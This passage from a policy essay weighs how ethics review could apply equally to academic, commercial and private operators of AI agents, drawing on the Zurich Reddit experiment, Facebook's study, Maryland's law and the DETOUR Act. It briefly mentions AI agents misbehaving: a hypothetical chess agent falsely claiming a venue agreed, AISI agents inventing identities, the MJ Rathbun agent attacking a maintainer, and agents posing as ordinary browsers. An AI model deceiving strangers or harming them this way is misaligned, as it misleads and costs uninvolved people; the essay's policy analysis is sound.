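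Ethics review deserves little credit for any of these changes at Reddit. If the experiment prompted the 2025 verification plan, it did so by causing a scandal. If the team had followed the committee's advice and asked the moderators, there would have been no scandal, and Reddit would have had one less reason to act.

### Journals, funders and laws

Journals can impose research standards on companies that want to publish. The journal that published the Facebook study required approval by the authors' review board and informed consent from all participants, but its editors published the paper anyway. The prospect of publication didn't stop the Zurich team from breaking the forum's rules, and the decision not to publish came only after the harm. By then, the draft had circulated, reporting that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans.

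Funders can set conditions before a study begins. The Social Science Research Council's grant programme for research on data from online networks added its own stage of ethics review. The council also planned to study whether the programme's safeguards worked. A funder could easily do the same for studies of agents. But the conditions bind only people who want the grant, and a company that pays for its own experiments doesn't need one.

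The American rules on drug trials and the testing rules in the EU's AI Act have extended research standards the furthest, and both compel companies to comply. They are good evidence that research standards can work outside universities, but they don't show that companies adopt these standards because academics set a good example. Lawmakers might copy a well-run system of review for agent studies, but they could also write rules for commercial agents without waiting for one.

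### Influence in the other direction

Researchers sometimes adopt companies' standards, as the Cornell researchers did when they relied on Facebook's data policy for consent. *Special Report*, an article on the 2014 dispute over the study, quotes a bioethicist who pointed out that nearly every platform ran tests of this kind and warned that the criticism could lead to research being done in secret.

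Researchers could make the same excuse for agents. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article guessed that the Zurich team might have told its committee that the forum was already full of bots, so a few more would do little harm, though the team didn't give that defence in public. Another reader, who moderates other sites, objected to outsiders deciding that a community is too rotten for its rules to deserve respect. If researchers may do whatever companies commonly do, the standard for research will fall each time commercial practice gets worse.

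But companies don't always behave worse. OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of discussions from the same Reddit forum and had recruited testers evaluate the arguments, so nobody on the forum had to argue with a bot. Neither Retraction Watch nor Alpert and Adams mention an ethics committee in connection with this test. The moderators held it up as a better example than the university team's experiment, which had been through ethics review.

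Criticism can also make companies more secretive. *Emotional Contagion*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports the view that companies kept running such experiments after 2014 but stopped talking about them. That is difficult to check. But Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that in August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company shouldn't release its user research, because an earlier leak had shown how people would misrepresent it. If other companies reach the same conclusion, outsiders will be less able to see whether anyone has adopted the researchers' precautions.

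Professional norms have little effect on anonymous operators. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did not answer to an employer, a journal or a funder. A research standard could have constrained that operator only through the rules of the services the agent used.

### Standards adopted by agent projects

People who build or study agents seem to rarely make public commitments to consent, disclosure or an opt-out. The clearest such commitment is AI Village's ban on unsolicited email. Willison quotes Binksmith's explanation that Pike had reacted strongly and that other people were more negative than the team had predicted. Binksmith didn't mention any ethics committee. AISI tightened its controls after discovering what its own agents had done.

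There is no sign that commercial operators copied AI Village. In August and September 2026, months after the Christmas emails, iLands agents were still pitching to strangers. They said they were AI, and one told Kgomo he was free to refuse. An ethics committee would probably have asked for both precautions, but iLands could have adopted them to satisfy the law or to make a better impression on customers.

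Even very little copying would matter. In the invented country, slow review of every study would roughly break even if operators responsible for 5% of the harm outside research reduced their share by 5%. But the calculation should count only copying that the review caused. Facebook's panel wouldn't count as a benefit of a new rule for academics, because Facebook created it in response to an outcry.

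The Facebook case suggests a more modest benefit. When the company needed a review process quickly, it could borrow one that universities had used for decades and hire someone who had run it. No comparable process exists yet for agents that write to strangers. If a committee worked out sensible conditions for such studies and published them, an agent company could adopt them after its first scandal. The committee could develop these conditions by reviewing a few of the riskier studies well, without reviewing every study that gives an agent a browser.

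## What rule would treat similar agents alike?

Regulators could end the unequal treatment of research and commercial agents by extending ethics review to companies or by exempting academics. James Grimmelmann, whose remark about exempting academics Mollen quotes, prefers the first. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he treats stopping "IRB laundering" as the most urgent repair. This is when a regulated institution escapes review and consent requirements by handing enough of its work to an unregulated one. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, he also wants the Common Rule to cover companies' research on social media users.

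Pointing out the inconsistency doesn't show whether to review both kinds of agents or neither. If a city inspects only one of two similar restaurants, it can treat them alike by inspecting both or neither. To choose, it has to know how much food poisoning the inspections prevent and what they cost. The Petrie-Flom Center made a similar point in 2015 about Meyer's A/B illusion. Even if people are wrong to be more outraged by a test than by a rollout, that doesn't mean researchers should skip review when no law requires it.

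Anyone who argues for extending review, or for removing it, therefore needs a further premise. Iphofen (2019), in *Ethical review should apply to non-academic research, too*, writes that if some research is worth monitoring, all of it should be. That claim alone would also allow monitoring none. His reasons for extending review are that academic research may be much less dangerous than unmonitored research, and that the difference in oversight encourages skilled researchers to leave universities for better-paid commercial work.

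### A chess afternoon

Suppose somebody gives an agent an email account and $500 and tells it to organize a free public chess afternoon. The agent writes to 40 halls and cafés, orders sandwiches from a baker and invites the local clubs. It tells the baker and the clubs that the library has agreed to provide a room while a librarian is still considering the request. The baker makes $200 worth of food, and 30 people arrive to find the door locked.

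Three operators in the same American city could run this agent. A university laboratory runs it to see how it handles an open-ended task and will publish the results. A company runs it for a customer, a board game shop. A private person runs it because there is nowhere nearby to play chess. The baker would be left with the same wasted sandwiches in each case, but the proposal to review agent experiments would require only the laboratory to get a committee's approval.

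### Exempting ordinary research

The simplest way to treat the three alike is to let the laboratory start without review as long as its agent does only what ordinary products do. The laboratory would have to use a model and safeguards that any customer can get, and follow the same usage policy as other customers. It couldn't plan to deceive anyone or leave a known error uncorrected. The laboratory would make these promises on a short form, and the university would check some of the forms and discipline researchers who lied.

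Levine, in *What the Facebook mood experiment says about current research ethics*, defends a narrower freedom. He thinks academics have a right to ask questions and write what they conclude, and that people should answer bad ideas with arguments instead of censoring them in advance. But he considers it problematic to manipulate people without their consent. His argument would protect a laboratory that interviewed the baker about AI, though it less clearly protects one whose agent orders sandwiches, which is why the comparison with products matters.

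That comparison can mislead, because an experiment may use an ordinary product to do something the product would never normally do. The dating site OkCupid gave some users bad matches to test whether its matching method worked. Grimmelmann (2015), in *Ethical Culture Clashes in Social Media Research*, distinguishes between serving users directly and learning how to serve them later. OkCupid defended the test as helpful to users in general, but Grimmelmann points out that their interests differ from those of the people who got the bad matches. An exemption should therefore depend on what the study does to people. If the laboratory planned to leave the false claim about the library uncorrected to see how many clubs checked it, the study would need review even though its software was on sale to everyone.

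Somebody also has to decide whether a study qualifies. The federal office that oversees American research protections recommends that researchers not decide this about their own work, because they have a conflict of interest. While revising the Common Rule, federal agencies proposed an online tool to determine whether a study was exempt. Institutions could have relied on the result without risking enforcement, as long as the researcher had described the study accurately. The agencies dropped the idea, apparently because they hadn't worked out the details in time for public comment. A similar tool for agent studies could include questions about deception and disabled safeguards, though researchers could still give false answers.

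A harder problem is that companies would set the standard for research. Several commercial agents already present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, so a laboratory's agent could do the same and remain exempt. If products became pushier, exempt research could too. Regulators could avoid this by writing a fixed list of permitted conduct, but then they would have to decide what is acceptable, a decision they were supposed to avoid by using products as the comparison.

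The exemption also does not protect the baker. Even if the laboratory filled in its form honestly, the agent could still make the mistake about the library. All three operators would be equally free to run it.

### Committees inside companies

Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, started with companies, which do not face the ethics review that researchers do. He worried that companies would use what they know about consumers against them, and cited banks that used software to process cash withdrawals and card payments at the times that would bring in the most overdraft fees.

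Calo suggested that each company that studies consumers on a large scale set up a small committee of employees with different kinds of training, such as law and engineering, and give it rules fixed in advance. The committee could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers. It would look harder at projects such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding their money back. Calo didn't want companies to go through university-style review, because they have to work quickly and at scale, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors.

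Companies would have reasons to cooperate. A committee might catch a scandal before it reached the newspapers. If the committee were robust and transparent enough, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, might also agree not to pursue companies that followed the committee's decisions. Calo called his proposal a thought experiment and expected companies to find many ways to game it. The accusations against Meta's lawyers suggest that his concern was justified.

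In the chess case, the company's committee would probably approve the agent quickly, because the games shop wants the event. The committee might never think about the baker, who isn't the company's customer. The review would take some employees' time, and nobody outside the company would enforce anything unless the FTC took an interest. The private person would have no committee.

### Maryland's law

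According to the Maryland Attorney General, a 2002 state law applies the federal research rules to all human-subjects research in Maryland, whoever pays for it. The attorney general can ask a court to stop an unlawful study. Review boards must also show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material, which would make it harder for a company to hide what its board was protecting. Counsel Stack's *§ 13-2002* lists the central provision in the state's 2026 code.

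The law followed failures in research at established institutions. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Human Subject Research* (2002) describes a lawsuit by families in a lead paint study, who said the researchers had found hazards in their homes and not warned them in time. It also describes the death in 2001 of a healthy 24-year-old volunteer at Johns Hopkins, which already had three review boards. This history supports improving the boards more than it supports requiring everyone else to go through them. According to the same analysis, the law would not affect small businesses.

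That expectation makes sense if the act only makes the source of funding irrelevant for covered research. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) read it as removing the clause that limits the main federal rules to research the federal government conducts, supports or regulates. The federal definition of research still applies. A laboratory in Maryland would therefore need approval for its chess study even if a private donor paid, as long as the baker or the guests counted as human subjects. The company wouldn't need approval, because it is organizing an event for a customer, and neither would the private person.

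Grimmelmann argued that the act made Facebook's and OkCupid's experiments illegal, and took the matter to Maryland's attorney general. Facebook replied that the law didn't apply to it. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* sided with Facebook, arguing that a company studying how to improve its own service isn't seeking generalizable knowledge. It also warned that Grimmelmann's reading might require a review board for a website that tried two headlines or a company that ran a taste test.

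Techdirt has a good point about headlines, but its argument is weaker for the emotional contagion study, which a scientific journal published as a finding about human emotions. It is unclear whether Maryland has ever enforced the act against a technology company. The attorney general also cannot duplicate federal enforcement or sue when a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted.

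### The DETOUR Act

The *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have required large internet companies that ran certain psychological experiments to have review boards. It covered services with more than 100 million logged-in users in any 30-day period. Each board would have had the power to approve, change or refuse the experiments. The company would have had to give the FTC the names of the board's members, what it paid them and any conflicts of interest.

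The bill also addressed the weak consent in the Facebook study. Users would have had to agree expressly to an experiment after reading a clear description, and accepting general terms of service wouldn't have counted. The bill would have let them withdraw their consent later. It would also have required the company to disclose the purpose of the research at least every 90 days to the users whose data it had studied.

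But the bill covered only experiments designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. The chess agent's task is to fill a room, so none of the three operators would have needed permission, even if the company were as large as OpenAI. The review would also have been less independent than the bill's wording suggests, since each company would have chosen its own board. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2023), the bill's main sponsor, described the board as "internal", though the FTC would have had to write rules protecting it from improper influence.

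Warner had introduced earlier versions in 2019 and 2021, according to The Record's *Senators take another shot at cracking down on ‘dark patterns’*. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* lists the 2023 bill as defunct, and there seems to be no newer one. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected that the 2019 version was so vague that the FTC could second-guess every design decision by an online company. The research provisions of the 2023 bill are fairly precise, but they would have covered almost nothing that agents do to strangers.

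### Reviewing every deployment

Neither Maryland's act nor the DETOUR bill would cover a company that just runs an agent for a customer. To close that gap, a law would have to require approval for ordinary use as well as research, and the number of approvals would quickly become unmanageable.

Suppose one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gives an agent one task a week that involves writing to a stranger. Reviewing each of those 1.2 million tasks for ten minutes would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers. It would also delay small events such as the games shop's chess afternoon.

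This problem was raised long before AI agents existed. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* notes that President Clinton and others had wanted to extend the rule to all research on people for moral reasons, but the prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, especially since most of the added studies would carry little risk. Iphofen, who wants wider review, admits that the ethics review system for Britain's health service could be overwhelmed if every activity resembling research needed its approval, and that nobody has worked out how to review companies and lobbying groups. He thinks administrative convenience is a bad reason to draw the line where it is. But a rule that needs thousands of reviewers for one company's product is more than inconvenient, because the reviewers would have to approve most tasks without reading them properly.

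Approving each product once would be more realistic. A committee couldn't foresee the chess afternoon, but it could require an event agent to get a venue's written agreement before telling anyone the venue had agreed. This would protect the baker from all of the company's customers, but not from the private person, who may have built the agent from free software and has no product to submit.

### Changing what triggers review

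In *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review*, Coleman proposes that review should depend on whether an activity exposes some people to more than minimal risk for the potential benefit of others, rather than on whether it is research.

He finds the present test, generalizable knowledge, ambiguous because every experience teaches something about other cases. He imagines a surgeon who randomly assigns patients to one of two procedures to find out which gives her better results. She will use the answer to treat later patients, but surgeons differ in skill, so it may be of little use to anyone else. It is hard to say whether she is doing research.

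Asking about her main purpose doesn't help much. Coleman points out that the law usually treats people as intending a result if they know it is almost certain to follow. He cites a judge's view that a hotel could be liable for an intentional wrong if it rented out a room knowing bedbugs would bite the guest. By the same reasoning, a company that logs a million runs of its event agent intends to produce generalizable knowledge if it knows it will learn how people usually respond, even if it only wants to serve customers. The definition could then cover much of what agent companies do every day.

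Coleman also thinks the test is too broad, because most activities that meet it are fairly harmless and the list of exempt studies doesn't cover them all. For example, a study in which researchers only record what happens when patients get their usual treatment may still need a board's approval because it involves a medical procedure, even though the patients would have had that procedure anyway.

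The Common Rule's definition of research is also too narrow, because it leaves out other activities that put some people at risk to benefit others. During an outbreak, health officials may map where infected people live. The map helps uninfected people avoid the disease, while those on it gain nothing and may face boycotts or violence. The definition excludes this mapping, as well as a journalist's investigation of a particular person, who may suffer as much as a study subject would.

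Under Coleman's trigger, probably none of the three chess organisers would need approval, because bakers and chess players already risk wasted orders and spoiled afternoons in ordinary life. But an operator might switch off the model's safeguards to see how the agent would treat a librarian who refused it a room. The librarian could then face an attack like the one on Shambaugh, for the benefit of whoever wanted the results. That risk would be a good reason for review, whichever of the three operators was responsible.

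However, Coleman limits his proposal to activities that federal agencies conduct or support. A laboratory with a federal grant would need approval for the test on the librarian, and the agencies that fund such work would enforce the rule. The company and the private person could still run the same test without approval. His trigger for review fits the relevant risk better than the present one, but his limit would leave much of the inequality in place.

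Without that limit, the rule could also cover a newspaper whose investigation may ruin a builder for the benefit of its readers, or a food delivery company that puts pedestrians at risk for the benefit of its customers. Requiring the newspaper to get a committee's permission would come close to censorship. Coleman says most journalism and public health work wouldn't need review, but someone would have to decide which projects did. He expects agencies to list the relevant types of activity and design a suitable review for each, and he accepts that this is less simple than a single rule.

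The trigger also requires estimating the risk before the work starts, which is hard when an agent chooses its own methods. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted software that fixed bugs, and may well have thought the risk to volunteers was minimal.

### The same duties for every operator

A fourth design keeps prior review for research and adds a few duties for everyone who runs an agent. They must name a person or organisation responsible for the agent. In every message, they must disclose that an AI is writing and explain how to reach whoever is responsible. They must also let recipients stop further contact with one reply.

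No law seems to put all these duties on every operator of an agent, but some laws and bills include parts of them. The EU's AI Act has a disclosure rule, and the DETOUR bill would have let people opt out of experiments.

These duties wouldn't have stopped the chess agent from making its false claim. But the baker could have called the responsible person before making the sandwiches, and would have known where to send the bill afterwards. The duties also apply to harms that any committee would consider too small to review.

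Suppose 1,000 customers of the event company each have an agent, and each agent may write to the baker until it gets a refusal. The baker would have to refuse 1,000 times. The company should therefore keep a shared list and apply one refusal to all its customers' agents. But the baker might lose a real order if a refusal were that broad, so the company would have to let the baker choose between blocking one sender and blocking them all.

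Requiring a named person is a problem for private operators, who may not want strangers to have their names and addresses. An email provider or model developer could instead hold the name, pass on complaints and disclose the name if a court ordered it. Shambaugh could then have reached the operator of MJ Rathbun without waiting for the operator to come forward.

Who enforces the rule would depend on the operator. The university could discipline the laboratory, and the FTC could act against the company. AcaWiki reports that Grimmelmann considers the FTC well placed to make companies disclose their research on users, because experimenting on people without telling them may be a deceptive trade practice. For the private person, enforcement would mostly fall to the services the agent uses. Those services can't easily detect an operator who registers under a false name, and an agent may invent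 identities of its own, as AISI's agents did.

The duties would be a small burden for most operators, but the laboratory would still have to pay for review and wait for it. The independent board that IFP consulted charged $1,105 for an opinion on one study, more than twice the chess agent's budget. The company and the private person could start the same day. This design therefore answers the complaint that companies and hobbyists owe strangers nothing, but researchers would still be the only ones who have to seek review before starting.

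### Comparing and combining the designs

The table shows what each design would mean for the chess agent with its safeguards on and no planned deception. It lists the three versions of company review separately.

| Design | Who must ask permission? | Who enforces it? | Main cost | Who slips through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt ordinary research | Nobody | The university | A short form | Researchers who hide a risky plan |
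| Calo's company committees | The company's staff, internally | The company, perhaps with FTC oversight | Employees' time | The private person, and harm to people who aren't customers |
| Maryland's act | The laboratory, if its study has human subjects | The attorney general | An application and a wait | The company and the private person |
| DETOUR Act | Nobody | The FTC | None for this event | All three |
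| Coleman's trigger | Probably nobody | Federal funding agencies | Deciding which activities are risky | Anyone without federal support, even when the risk is high |
| Same duties, with research review kept | The laboratory | Universities, the FTC and online services | Review for the laboratory, a contact person and a refusal list for everyone | Operators who hide their identity |

The exemption and the shared duties complement each other. The exemption would let the laboratory start as quickly as the company, and under the shared duties all three operators would owe the baker a responsible person, an honest disclosure and a way to end the contact.

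Review would then apply only to plans that deliberately deceive people or remove safeguards. For these plans, Coleman is right that the purpose of the activity shouldn't decide whether it needs review, and Maryland's act suggests how to stop the source of the money from deciding it. The laboratory would need approval if it wanted its agent to keep naming the library after the librarian had refused. The company would need approval for the same test, even if it only wanted to learn which invitations fill a room, so the laboratory couldn't avoid review by asking the company to run the test.

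A committee could probably cope with this number of applications, because few people arranging a chess afternoon need their agent to lie about the venue. Sellers who lie for profit would already be breaking consumer law and wouldn't apply. The private person would have to apply too, but could easily ignore the rule, and probably nobody would notice until the baker complained.
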